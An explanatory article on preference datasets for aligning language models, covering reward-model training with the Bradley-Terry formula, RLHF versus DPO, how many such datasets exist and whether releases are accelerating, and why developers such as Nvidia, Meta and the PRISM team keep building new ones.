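# The growing number of preference datasets for aligning language models, and how little they have been compared

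## What is a preference dataset, and what does a reward model learn from it?

A preference dataset is a collection of prompts to a language model, each with two or more responses and a record of which response someone judged better. Developers use these datasets to tune chatbots towards answers people like, either through a reward model (a second model that scores responses) or by training on the comparisons directly. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) wrote that new preference datasets were appearing "with increasing frequency" and that there were "no existing efforts to measure and compare" them. They then made a first attempt, comparing four datasets by size, label noise and the contrast between responses.

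### One preference pair

PyTorch's documentation page *Preference Datasets* gives a very short example. The pair is invented but has every part that a real one has.

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Prompt | What do I do when I have a hole in my trousers? |
| Chosen response | Fix the hole. |
| Rejected response | Take them off. |

Real pairs are longer, and the prompt is often a whole conversation up to the point where the two responses diverge. The same page reproduces part of a pair from HH-RLHF, a dataset that the AI company Anthropic built to train models to be helpful and harmless. A user wants help with a grandmother's phone. In the chosen response the assistant asks how it can help, while in the rejected one it digresses into "self-management behaviors" that the grandmother could try on her own.

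Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his online textbook, that the chosen response in a pair only has to be better than the rejected one. Both can be wrong, and a model can still learn something from the pair.

Developers get prompts from a variety of sources. Shen and colleagues mention an early summarization dataset of 64,000 pairs with prompts from Reddit, and WebGPT, an OpenAI project that took its prompts from existing question-answering datasets. For Llama 3, Meta's family of language models, annotators held conversations with the models and compared responses at each turn. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that 82% of the resulting data was general English, with the rest split among coding, languages other than English, and reasoning and tool use. A reward model trained on this data therefore learns from far more comparisons of answers to everyday questions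 than of code.

The responses usually come from language models, though OpenAssistant and Stanford Human Preferences compare texts that people wrote. For HH-RLHF, Anthropic drew both responses from models of one family. Meta sampled its two responses from different models, partly for variety. A developer can also make one response worse on purpose. In *Lecture 8* of his book's course, Lambert asks a model to describe the ocean in all lowercase, asks again without the lowercase instruction, and uses the second answer as the rejected response to the first prompt. Code can check which answer is in lowercase, so no annotator has to label the pair. Lambert also considers on-policy data very important, meaning pairs whose responses come from the model in training or a close relative, because models phrase things differently. He concedes that there is little public documentation for this.

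Many preference labels come from paid annotators, who work from long written instructions. Others come from users, for instance when ChatGPT shows someone two answers and asks which is better. A language model can also do the judging, which is called AI feedback. For UltraFeedback, a popular AI feedback dataset, the developers had a model rate several responses to each prompt, then paired the highest-rated response with a random lower-rated one. Annotators often also record how strongly they prefer a response. Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale, and Meta used four levels from "marginally better" to "significantly better". Most of this detail disappears before training. Anthropic reduced its scale to better or worse, and Meta used the two stronger levels and threw out pairs whose responses were too similar.

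### From comparisons to scores

To make a reward model, developers usually take a language model and add a layer that turns its internal representation of a prompt *x* and a response *y* into a single number, the score *r(x, y)*. But the dataset has no scores in it, only comparisons. The bridge is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. With *y_w* for the chosen ("winning") response and *y_l* for the rejected ("losing") one, the Bradley-Terry model gives the probability that a labeller prefers the first:

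$$P = \sigma(d), \qquad d = r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l), \qquad \sigma(d) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}$$

Here *d* is the difference between the two scores, and the function σ squeezes it into a probability between 0 and 1. Training then adjusts the reward model so that the recorded labels come out as probable as possible, which amounts to minimizing this loss, averaged over all pairs:

$$L = -\log \sigma(d)$$

Suppose a half-trained reward model gives "Fix the hole" a score of 2.5 and "Take them off" a score of 1.5. The difference is 1.0, so the predicted probability that an annotator picks the first is σ(1.0), or 73%, and the loss is −ln 0.73, about 0.31. If the annotator clicked the wrong button and the dataset records "Take them off" as the chosen response, the scores are the same, but the difference (chosen minus rejected) is now −1.0. The recorded label has a predicted probability of only 27%, and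 the loss rises to 1.31.

The direction of learning flips too. Each training step pushes the two scores apart, in favour of whichever response carries the "chosen" label, with a force equal to one minus the predicted probability of that label. With the right label the force is 0.27. With the reversed label it is 0.73, and it points the wrong way. The effect grows with the model's confidence:

| Score difference | Predicted preference | Loss, label correct | Loss, label reversed |
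|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1.0 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 3.0 | 95% | 0.05 | 3.05 |

One bad label among thousands does little harm, and the formula is designed to account for some disagreement. If 100 people judged the trousers pair and 27 of them preferred "Take them off", the average loss over their labels would be lowest at a score difference of almost exactly 1.0. A well-fitted difference therefore reflects how lopsided the vote was. Randomly reversing labels shrinks the difference towards zero, but the order of the two responses doesn't change unless more than half of the labels are reversed.

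The predicted preference depends only on the difference between the two scores. Scores of 102.5 and 101.5 would give the same 73%, and adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt would not change any prediction. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes reward-model training as logistic regression on reward differences and warns against reading the output as an absolute measurement. If an answer about trousers scores 4 and an answer about tax law scores 7, the tax answer is not necessarily better.

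The formula also gives every response one underlying score, which implies that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should tend to prefer A to C. Raheja and Pochhi (2026) note in their survey of methods, *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, that people sometimes prefer C to A instead, because a different quality decides each comparison. Annotators also differ from one another, and pairwise labels alone are not enough to work out which groups of annotators wanted what. The reward model then learns a compromise that may suit none of them.

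### What people do with the pairs

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the older use. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, break it into three phases. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on good example answers. Next they sample pairs of responses from it, collect labels and train the reward model. In the last phase the policy, which is the language model they are tuning, writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses likelier. The usual algorithm is proximal policy optimization (PPO). What it maximizes is

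$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where the second term is a penalty that grows as the policy π drifts away from the model it started as, π_ref, and β sets how heavy the penalty is. The penalty is there because no annotator ever looked at the new responses. Their scores are extrapolations from the dataset, and they get less reliable the further the policy moves from the kind of text the reward model was accurate on.

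Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method Rafailov and colleagues proposed, does without the separate reward model. They started from a known result: for any reward, the policy that maximizes the expression above has an exact formula. Turned around, that formula gives the reward in terms of the policy. Up to a term that depends only on the prompt, a response's score is β times the logarithm of how much likelier the policy is to write it than the starting model was. The leftover term cancels when one score is subtracted from the other, so the score, written *s* here, can go straight into the Bradley-Terry loss:

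$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(s(y_w) - s(y_l)\big), \qquad s(y) = \beta \log \dfrac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}$$

Minimizing this makes the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one. With β at 0.1, a score difference of 1.0 means the odds of writing "Fix the hole" over "Take them off" have grown by a factor of e^10, about 22,000. During training, the policy only computes the probabilities of responses already in the dataset and doesn't need to write any of its own.

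A reward-model benchmark is a small preference dataset that developers keep for testing. The first widely used one, RewardBench, has 2,985 prompts with two responses each, according to *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), and covers chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning. A reward model's accuracy is the share of pairs in which it scores the better response higher, so random guessing gets about 50%. The successor, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), has 1,865 prompts in six domains. Most of them have one correct response and three wrong ones, which lowers the chance level to 25%. Accuracy on both benchmarks depends only on the order of the scores, so a winning margin of 0.1 counts as much as one of 3.0. The exception is a set of questions in *RewardBench 2* with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, where a reward model loses marks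 if it favours red over green too strongly. Researchers disagree about how well any of these results predict the quality of the chatbot trained with the reward model.

### One dataset, two uses

The same preference pairs can be used for RLHF or DPO. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) finds that both losses are the log-sigmoid of a difference in scores and differ only in where the scores come from. Malik and colleagues worked with the preference mixture behind Tülu 3, an openly documented family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. The mixture had been used for both methods. DPO on this data raised the starting model's average over nine tests from 54.1 to 60.3. PPO reached about the same average with most of the decent reward models they tried, and the best PPO run exceeded it.

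A dataset that is good for training a reward model is not necessarily good for DPO. A reward model only has to recognize the better response, so a pair of poor answers is useful if one is clearly better. In DPO, the policy also becomes more likely to write the chosen response. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) found that the quality of the chosen response dominates the outcome, and that the quality of the rejected response matters much less. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes another open model, however, attributes gains to the size of the gap in quality between the two responses. Its developers got these gains by taking responses that had stopped being useful for ordinary fine-tuning and pairing them with worse ones.

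The age of the data matters as well. Meta tuned Llama 3 in six rounds, and in each round the reward model got all the preference data collected so far while DPO got only the latest batches. This is probably because older pairs contain responses from weaker models, which still illustrate good and bad answers but no longer resemble what the current policy writes. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) goes further and describes separate DPO datasets for the smaller and the larger model in a recent Japanese family. Raheja and Pochhi give a theoretical reason why DPO is more demanding about its data. If good responses are missing from a fixed dataset, DPO cannot find them, whereas a policy trained with PPO can generate them by chance and have them scored.

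Some direct evidence comes from *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025), which tries the same selection of data on both reward models and DPO. Its method is meant to pick out the most useful tenth of a dataset. Reward models trained on that tenth beat those trained on the full dataset in about two thirds of cases. The advantage was larger with DPO, perhaps because the method ranks pairs by DPO's own score difference.

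Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) made a cleaner comparison in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* by holding the data fixed. They trained ordinary reward models and DPO-style ones on UltraFeedback, with the same loss and the same six starting models, then tested how well each ranked new responses. When they paraphrased or translated the test responses, the ordinary reward models were more often the more accurate ones. On mathematics and code, the DPO-style models did as well or better. Razin and colleagues attribute the difference to the DPO-style models' greater dependence on wording. A DPO-style score is built from the probabilities of particular words, so raising it for one response may not raise it for a paraphrase, and can even lower it. An ordinary reward model scores an internal representation of the response, which is likely to be similar for a paraphrase. A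 ranking of datasets by the reward models they produce may therefore not hold for DPO.

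## How many preference datasets are there, and are they appearing faster?

By March 2025 the Hugging Face Hub, a website where developers share models and data, had about 5,000 datasets in the usual format for preference pairs. Many are copies, translations or mixtures of a few originals, and research papers discuss perhaps a few dozen by name. There is no complete list. *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, a 2024 survey, says one is difficult to compile because the number of datasets keeps growing.

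### The main releases

*Datasets for Large Language Models*, a survey from early 2024, lists dates and sizes for 16 preference datasets. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives dates for nine general-purpose ones, ending with its own. Most of the older entries below come from these two lists.

| Released | Dataset | Size | Source of responses | Source of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
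| Sept 2020 | OpenAI summarization comparisons | 64,000 pairs | Models and people | Annotators |
| Dec 2021 | WebGPT | 19,578 pairs | OpenAI models | Annotators |
| 2021 or later | Stanford Human Preferences | 385,563 pairs | Reddit users | Reddit votes |
| April 2022 | HH-RLHF | 169,352 pairs | Anthropic models | Crowdworkers |
| April 2023 | OpenAssistant | 161,000 messages | Volunteers | Volunteers |
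| June 2023 | Chatbot Arena conversations | 33,000 pairs | 20 models | Site visitors |
| July 2023 | PKU-SafeRLHF | 361,903 pairs | Models | Annotators |
| Oct 2023 | UltraFeedback | 63,967 prompts | 17 models | GPT-4 |
| Nov 2023 | Nectar | 183,000 prompts | Models | GPT-4 |
| Nov 2023 | HelpSteer | About 37,000 samples | Models | Annotators |
| 2024 | PRISM | 1,500 participants | 21 models | The participants |
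| Oct 2024 | Chatbot Arena pairs in the PPE benchmark | 16,000 pairs | Models | Site visitors |
| Oct 2024 | Skywork-Preference | 80,000 pairs | Existing datasets | People and models |
| Oct 2024 | HelpSteer2-Preference | 9,125 pairs | Models | 3–5 annotators per pair |
| 2024 | Tülu 3 mixture | 272,898 pairs | Existing datasets and new model responses | Mostly models |
| March 2025 | HelpSteer3-Preference | 40,476 pairs | 17 models | 3–5 annotators per pair |
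| July 2025 | SynPref-40M | 40 million pairs | Over 40 existing sources | People and models |
| Oct 2026 | CreativePreferences | 183,708 news stories, plus other sets | People | Editors, juries and others |

Dataset sizes are hard to compare because sources count different things. UltraFeedback has four scored answers to each prompt, which make six possible pairs, so its 63,967 prompts can yield up to about 384,000 pairs. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) describes a training mixture that takes 340,025 samples from it. Shen and colleagues count 64,000 pairs in the summarization data, but the 2024 survey lists 193,841 entries, probably because it includes summaries that annotators rated one at a time. The date of Stanford Human Preferences is also uncertain, because the survey's date of October 2021 may be that of a related paper.

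OpenAI's two early releases each covered a single task. HH-RLHF was the first open, general-purpose dataset of human preferences, according to *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024). Wang and colleagues group later datasets into generations. In late 2023, the developers of UltraFeedback and Nectar used GPT-4 instead of human annotators, while the chip company Nvidia still used human annotators for HelpSteer but trained and checked them more thoroughly. A year later, the AI company Skywork selected good pairs from existing datasets, and Nvidia began asking three to five people about every pair. Nvidia's 2025 release used more than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries. It covers 14 programming languages and 13 natural languages, whereas nearly all the earlier general-purpose datasets that Wang and colleagues list are in English only.

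Unlike most of the others, PRISM records who its annotators are. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey written for statisticians, recommends it because this information lets researchers study disagreement between groups of people instead of treating it as noise. Community Alignment, another recent collection, has relatively more talk about morals, relationships and self-image than Chatbot Arena or HH-RLHF, according to *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), a November study of flattery in language models.

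SynPref-40M, by far the largest entry, contains no newly written responses. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, gathered public pairs from Hugging Face, removed exact duplicates and had people and language models check the labels. They kept 26 million of the 40 million pairs. It is unclear whether anyone else can use the result. A reader asked on the discussion page for *Skywork-Reward-V2* whether the company would publish the dataset, and the page shows no reply from the developers.

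The main addition from 2026 is CreativePreferences, introduced in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026). Its labels come from decisions that people made for their own reasons, not at an AI developer's request. The largest finished part records which of 183,708 news stories appeared on a homepage. Another part has 11,613 academic papers, 960 of which won a best-paper award. The dataset also includes bounties from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. Many of the labels are yes-or-no decisions about single works, so a developer who wants preference pairs has to match winners with losers first. In October 2026, the dataset's developers were still downloading entries from a short-story contest.

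### Is the rate going up?

The 2024 survey has one dataset from 2020, three from 2021, one from 2022 and 11 from 2023. Recent releases are easier to find than forgotten ones, which exaggerates the jump, but 11 against one is a large difference. The list by Wang and colleagues extends into 2025, with one dataset from 2022, four from 2023, three from 2024 and one from the first quarter of 2025. They chose only a few prominent datasets, so the drop from four to three means little. Still, their list gives no reason to think that the acceleration continued after 2023.

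A broader count comes from Hugging Face's *Direct Preference Optimization Datasets*, a collection that a program assembles by searching the site for datasets with columns named "prompt", "chosen" and "rejected". The collection grew from 4,412 items around late December 2024 to 5,007 by 13 March 2025. That is 595 more in about 80 days, or seven to eight a day. The search misses datasets with other column names, and a ten-row test upload counts the same as HH-RLHF.

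A growing total doesn't show that preference datasets are appearing faster. If seven appeared every day, the total would keep growing at a constant rate. Counts from two dates give only one average rate, so they can't show whether the rate has changed.

A rough comparison with earlier releases is still possible. The format is used mainly for DPO (Rafailov et al., May 2023). If hardly any such datasets existed before then, the collection grew by an average of seven or eight a day to reach 4,412 by the end of 2024, the same pace as in early 2025. If nearly all of the 4,412 appeared during 2024, the pace that year was about 12 a day and had slowed by early 2025. Under either assumption, releases did not speed up in early 2025. The total also changes when owners delete datasets or reformat old ones, which makes these estimates less certain.

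Developers are adding datasets of all kinds to Hugging Face faster than before. The site had 136,906 datasets on 26 April 2024, 538,674 on 2 November 2025 and 1,059,710 by 15 June 2026. Developers added an average of about 720 a day between the first two dates and about 2,300 a day between the last two.

Preference datasets probably grew more slowly than the Hub as a whole. Their collection grew by 13% in those 80 days, while the Hub grew by an average of a little over 20% per 80 days between April 2024 and November 2025. AI World's *Hugging Face reaches 1 million datasets on their platform* (2026) names robotics and reinforcement learning as the fastest-growing category, meaning data such as demonstrations and sensor readings for robots. The Hub's growth is therefore poor evidence of how fast preference datasets are growing.

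In April 2024, five of the 30 entries on the first page of the site's list of trending datasets were preference datasets. In June 2026, judging by the names, HH-RLHF was the only one left, and three of the top four entries had Anthropic's model Fable 5 in their titles. Developers' interest seems to have moved elsewhere, although trending lists measure attention rather than how many datasets are released.

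### Copies, mixtures and translations

One of the five trending preference datasets in April 2024, orpo-dpo-mix-40k, was derived from existing ones. The documentation of Oumi, a toolkit for training models, lists seven sources, two of which, Capybara-Preferences and toxic-dpo-v0.2, were on the same trending page. The mixture also contains cleaned-up versions of UltraFeedback and of Intel's set of about 13,000 Orca pairs. A filter then removed chosen answers with phrases typical of GPT models.

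UltraFeedback appears repeatedly in other collections. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) reports that the mixture behind Tülu 3 draws on more than seven datasets, including UltraFeedback. UltraFeedback also supplies 43% of the roughly 796,000 samples in the eight-part mixture from *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors*. Researchers at Columbia University uploaded copies of UltraFeedback, Nectar and the Orca pairs for their own project, and Columbia-NLP's *LION-datasets* lists these as separate datasets. This reuse complicates comparisons, because a reward model trained on the Tülu 3 mixture and one trained on UltraFeedback share some of their training data.

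Translation also adds to the count. *DPO datasets for DE*, a list of German datasets from the community project DIBT, had six entries in 2024. Four appear from their names to derive from the Orca pairs, and two of those four are German versions of the same 12,900 pairs, made by different people. A fifth reuses conversations from OpenAssistant.

Developers can also keep the prompts and change the model that responds to them. In May 2024, 2A2I, a group that works on Arabic, made four preference datasets from Aya, a collection of prompts and answers. Each dataset had 13,000 to 14,000 rows and used responses from a different model. 2A2I then did the same with a second collection. At the time, only 14 languages had preference datasets, while Aya had human-written answers in 71. A Hugging Face post that month recommended a similar method, in which a language model writes a second answer to each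 Aya prompt and another model picks the better one.

A derived dataset can still add something new. A list of human preference datasets on GitHub includes a version of HH-RLHF's 42,000 harmlessness pairs in which GPT-4 rewrote the chosen responses. The prompts and rejected responses are unchanged, but a reward model could learn something quite different from this version. The list stops at about the spring of 2023, before UltraFeedback, which shows how quickly such catalogues go out of date.

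Nobody has counted how many of the 5,007 datasets on Hugging Face are original. The best indication comes from Liu and colleagues, who set out to collect as many public preference pairs as licences allowed and ended up with a little over 40 sources, some of which were themselves mixtures. So the number of substantial, independent collections is probably in the dozens.

### How many contain human labels?

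People supplied the preferences in 11 of the 16 datasets in the 2024 survey, and models supplied them in four. In the remaining one, a Chinese medical dataset, the developer treated the real doctor's reply as chosen and the model's as rejected.

The balance is different if one counts pairs. In the mixture from *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors*, about a third of the samples have human labels, including Reddit votes. When Liu and colleagues began building SynPref-40M, fewer than a million of its 40 million pairs, or less than 3%, had human labels. Over 99% of the 40 million pairs contain a prompt or response that a model wrote.

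There is no figure for the share of the Hugging Face collection that has human labels, because a column called "chosen" doesn't show who did the choosing. The share is probably small, given how many entries are like the Arabic and German ones above. It is also hard to define, because a German translation of a human-labelled pair still has a human label in some sense, even though the labeller never read the German.

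### A few datasets get most of the use

Researchers keep using the same few datasets despite the thousands of uploads. Shen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that "a select few" public datasets were in common use. In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) counted more than 1,000 citations of HH-RLHF and more than 200 models trained on it. They also read 100 of the most relevant papers citing it and found that fewer than half were about safety, although Anthropic had collected much of the data for that purpose. Most used the dataset to test new training methods or cited it as background.

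Two years later, little had changed. HH-RLHF had 34,000 recent downloads in April 2024 and 32,500 in June 2026, though Anthropic had not updated it since May 2023. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), a survey from October, still puts it first among the best-known preference datasets. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) trained its reward models on 130,000 samples, mostly from Skywork's 2024 release and UltraFeedback.

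Researchers keep using older datasets partly out of familiarity. A researcher with a new training method wants to compare results with earlier papers, so the old dataset is the convenient choice even if a newer one is better. New datasets can therefore appear faster without changing what people train on.

### After 2024

Liu and colleagues wrote in 2025 that progress in open preference datasets had been stagnant since September 2024, the same month in which Shen and colleagues described ever more frequent releases. Liu and colleagues found that 16 of the 20 best reward models on RewardBench shared a base model or had very similar training data. This suggests that few new datasets were good enough to displace the old ones, but it is little evidence of how many were released, so the two statements are compatible.

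Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards may have slowed releases. In this method, a program checks the policy's answer to a maths problem or runs its code, so developers don't need preference pairs for those tasks. The effect could be large, since coding and maths made up 40% of the prompts in SynPref-40M. Liu and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both argue that preferences are still necessary where no program can check the answer, as with a story.

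Some newer datasets fit that argument. The timeline in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) includes five preference test sets from April to October 2025. All five involve human judgement, and two are entirely about writing. But Wang and colleagues included code in their 2025 release, and CreativePreferences has sections on code and maths. The effect of the switch to checkable answers on the number of releases is unknown, because no one has published counts of new preference datasets from before and after it.

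Preference datasets could fairly be described as appearing with "increasing frequency" up to the end of 2023. For 2024 that description is plausible but unproven. For 2025 and 2026 there is evidence that the total grew, but no sign that the rate did. Hugging Face records when each dataset was created, so someone could settle the question by counting new preference datasets each month, excluding copies.

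## Why do researchers and companies keep releasing new ones?

Developers of preference datasets usually complain that the older ones use responses from weak models, have unreliable labels, leave out whole languages and groups of people, or have licences that rule out commercial use. They also point to the secrecy of the large AI companies. Observers mostly add that labels have become much cheaper and that researchers get credit for publishing something new.

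### Old responses lose their value

In *HelpSteer2* (2024), Wang, Dong and colleagues said a main reason for creating Nvidia's second preference dataset was that existing datasets were becoming outdated. As language models improve, they wrote, open datasets such as HH-RLHF and OpenAssistant "need to be updated to remain effective for reward modeling".

Preference data can become less useful as models improve, even if its labels are still correct. If an annotator in 2022 preferred a clear answer to a muddled one, the clear answer is still better, but a reward model learns little from that pair if the policy it will score no longer writes muddled answers.

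Helpfulness ratings tracked correctness more closely and coherence less closely in Nvidia's HelpSteer2 than in the first HelpSteer. Annotators scored each response from 0 to 4 on helpfulness and four other qualities, including coherence and correctness. Between the two datasets, the correlation between correctness and helpfulness rose from 0.85 to 0.94, while the correlation between coherence and helpfulness fell from 0.63 to 0.50. Average coherence rose from 3.30 to 3.64. Once nearly every response is coherent, the useful skill is telling a right answer from a plausible wrong one. Stronger models probably don't explain the whole change, because the first dataset also had different prompts, all of them business tasks with long documents.

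Even an excellent response is less useful if it is unlike anything the new model would write. This is the argument for on-policy data, whose responses come from the model being trained or a closely related one.

DPO might have little effect when the model being trained is very unlikely to write the responses in the dataset. If it would write either response in a pair only once in a billion tries, doubling the odds of the chosen one hardly changes what users see. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) describes tuning on fixed preference data as mostly reweighting behaviour the model already has.

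*CroCo* (2026) tested the effect on EuroLLM-9B, a multilingual model. DPO on the model's own responses beat the baseline in 10 of 14 settings. With responses from another model, aya-3B, scores rose by at most 1.7 points and often stayed flat or fell slightly. *CroCo* attributes the gap to the origin of the responses rather than their quality, but aya-3B is a much smaller model, so quality may have played some part.

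However, old responses are not always worse. In *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice ...?*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) trained three models on either the responses in UltraFeedback or responses each model had just written. The same ranking model labelled both sets, so only the responses differed. The scores below are length-adjusted win rates against a fixed set of reference answers.

| Model | Before training | After UltraFeedback responses | After its own responses |
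|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.6% | 27.7% | 34.0% |
| Zephyr-7B | 8.1% | 20.8% | 13.7% |
| Phi-2 | 5.8% | 6.0% | 4.2% |

Llama gained three times as much from its own responses as from UltraFeedback, while Zephyr gained less than half as much. But after one round of tuning on UltraFeedback, Zephyr gained 12.5 points from its own responses and only 3.0 from more UltraFeedback data. Sun and colleagues conclude that a model needs varied responses early in tuning and high-quality ones later. An old dataset may therefore still suit a model that has had little tuning, even when it no longer helps a stronger one.

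Ageing is a better explanation for why developers make new data than for why they publish it. About 86% of the responses in HelpSteer2 came from Nvidia's own models, so the dataset was close to on-policy for Nvidia and for hardly anyone else. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) instead used 21 models from different developers to avoid what they call "data staleness". That may slow the ageing, but it also makes most of the responses off-policy for any one developer.

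### Distrust of earlier labels

In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang and colleagues at Nvidia criticize both the human and the AI labels in earlier datasets. They say HH-RLHF and OpenAssistant relied on crowdworkers or volunteers with limited quality control. They consider GPT-4's labels in UltraFeedback and Nectar an improvement, but argue that GPT-4's accuracy limits the quality of both datasets. GPT-4 picked the better response in only 86% of RewardBench's pairs, and it tends to prefer its own responses and those of models trained to answer as it does.

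The 86% figure comes from a benchmark that Wang and colleagues reject for comparing the best reward models, partly because GPT-4 decided which answers were correct in some cases. This should favour GPT-4, so its real accuracy may be even lower than 86%.

For HelpSteer2, Nvidia hired about 1,000 annotators in the United States through Scale AI, a data-labelling company, up from 200 for the first HelpSteer. At least three people rated each response, and two more joined if the first three disagreed strongly about its helpfulness. Reviewers then checked every annotation at least twice. Nvidia and Scale AI discarded about half of the annotations.

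Wang and colleagues measured agreement between annotators with a weighted form of Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. For helpfulness, kappa rose from 0.47 to 0.71 after Nvidia clarified the guidelines, removed unreliable annotators and kept only the three most similar ratings of each response. It rose to 0.79 when Nvidia also dropped the samples with the widest remaining disagreement. Part of this rise is automatic, because discarding ratings that disagree would raise kappa even if nobody had become more careful.

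### Missing subjects, languages and people

HelpSteer2 left out code and every language except English because Nvidia didn't expect its annotators to be competent in them. In May 2024, the preference datasets on the Hugging Face Hub covered only 14 languages.

Nvidia tried to fill some of these gaps with a release in March 2025. For *HelpSteer3*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recruited more than 7,000 annotators from over 80 countries. The release includes preferences, written feedback on responses, and responses that people edited using that feedback. Of the preference pairs, 22% concern code, 20% are in languages other than English, and 12% concern science, engineering or mathematics. Annotators for code needed experience as software engineers, and those for science needed a relevant degree.

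In a presentation of the dataset, Wang and colleagues said they used annotators from many regions "to reflect Global Preferences". Their collection method partly defeats that purpose because, as with HelpSteer2, they kept only the three annotations that agreed most and dropped samples on which even those three differed widely. *HelpSteer3* defends keeping the three closest annotations on the grounds that outliers tend to be mistaken. That makes sense for a bug in a program, but an annotator who disagrees with the others about religion or family may just have a different opinion.

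Two other datasets keep that disagreement on purpose.

| | HelpSteer2 | HelpSteer3-Preference | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 10,681 pairs | 40,476 pairs | 27,172 sets of responses | 233,319 comparisons |
| People | About 1,000 | Over 6,400 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Location | United States | 77 countries or regions | Born in 75 countries | US, France, Italy, Brazil, India |
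| Languages | English | English and 13 others | Almost all English | 66% not English |
| Task | Rate each response on five qualities | Say which is better and by how much | Rate each response from 1 to 100 | Pick the best of four |
| Strong disagreement | Removed | Removed | Kept | Kept |

Kirk and colleagues had four complaints about existing datasets. Most recorded only which of two responses won, their samples of people were small or biased, they included little information about those people, and they rarely documented which values the labels were supposed to express. For their own dataset, PRISM, participants first answered a survey about their background and what they wanted from a language model. Each then held up to six conversations, with two on any topic, two on something important to them and two on something controversial. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the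 participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The researchers gave no guidelines on what a good answer was, because they wanted to find out what different people thought.

PRISM includes samples matched to the census for the United Kingdom and the United States, but its participants overall are disproportionately white, Western and educated, and all speak English.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues made Community Alignment at Meta to address a different problem, which they describe in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025). Recruiting varied people is not enough if the responses they choose between all express similar values. Suppose a user writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would prefer a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If all four candidate responses are secular, the dataset cannot record that difference.

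One study surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and put the same everyday prompts to 21 language models. It sorted answers along two scales from research on world values, one running from traditional and religious values to secular ones, and the other from economic and physical security to individual autonomy. People varied widely on both scales, but in English, all 21 models leaned towards the secular and autonomous ends, which matched only 41% of people's preferences. In 60–80% of cases, a set of four responses from one model contained no traditional answer, or none that put security first.

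As a remedy, they asked one model to write four responses together and told it that the four should represent diverse values. This raised the share of sets with at least one traditional answer from 15% to 60%. They then fine-tuned models towards each kind of value, using PRISM's prompts with different sets of responses. Models tuned on PRISM's original responses beat the untuned ones only about as often as expected by chance, while those tuned on the deliberately varied responses won about 70–90% of the time. GPT-4o both chose the preferred responses and judged the results, so the experiment shows that models can learn such preferences from varied responses, but not how well they would satisfy actual people.

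Community Alignment uses this method for the first turn of each conversation. At least ten people judged the same responses to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how their opinions differ. Annotators also explained 44% of their choices in writing.

Zhang and colleagues wrote that OpenAssistant was the only other open, multilingual dataset of human preferences they knew of. Nvidia had released one four months earlier, and the statement was still in the February 2026 revision of Zhang and colleagues' paper. New datasets can evidently come out faster than even the developers of similar ones notice them.

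### Licences

HH-RLHF and OpenAssistant have permissive licences, so companies can train commercial models on them. OpenAI and other providers, however, forbid customers from using their models' output to develop competing models. According to *HelpSteer2*, this creates a legal risk for companies that train on datasets with GPT-4 labels, such as UltraFeedback and Nectar. Companies therefore had to choose between older data that they could use freely and more effective data that they might not be allowed to use.

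Nvidia says it wanted to close this gap. Most of HelpSteer2's prompts came from ShareGPT, a site where people shared their ChatGPT conversations. Nvidia kept only the users' messages and had one of its own models write new replies. For HelpSteer3, it generated responses with models whose licences allow commercial use, and signed a contract with the French company Mistral to cover two others. Both datasets have a CC-BY-4.0 licence, which lets anyone use them, even commercially, as long as they credit the source.

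Because of this caution, the data includes no responses from the strongest closed models of the time, so it may become outdated sooner. Nvidia may also have a commercial motive. It sells the chips that other companies use for training, and probably benefits when more of them can tune their own models. This motive is a guess based on Nvidia's business, whereas Nvidia itself makes the legal argument.

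### What the large developers don't publish

Most companies that sell language models don't share their preference data. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) read the public documentation for six model series (GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, Gemma and Qwen). Only Anthropic's early work on Claude came with its preference data, HH-RLHF. OpenAI had released two datasets, the summarization comparisons and WebGPT, before the GPT models in the survey.

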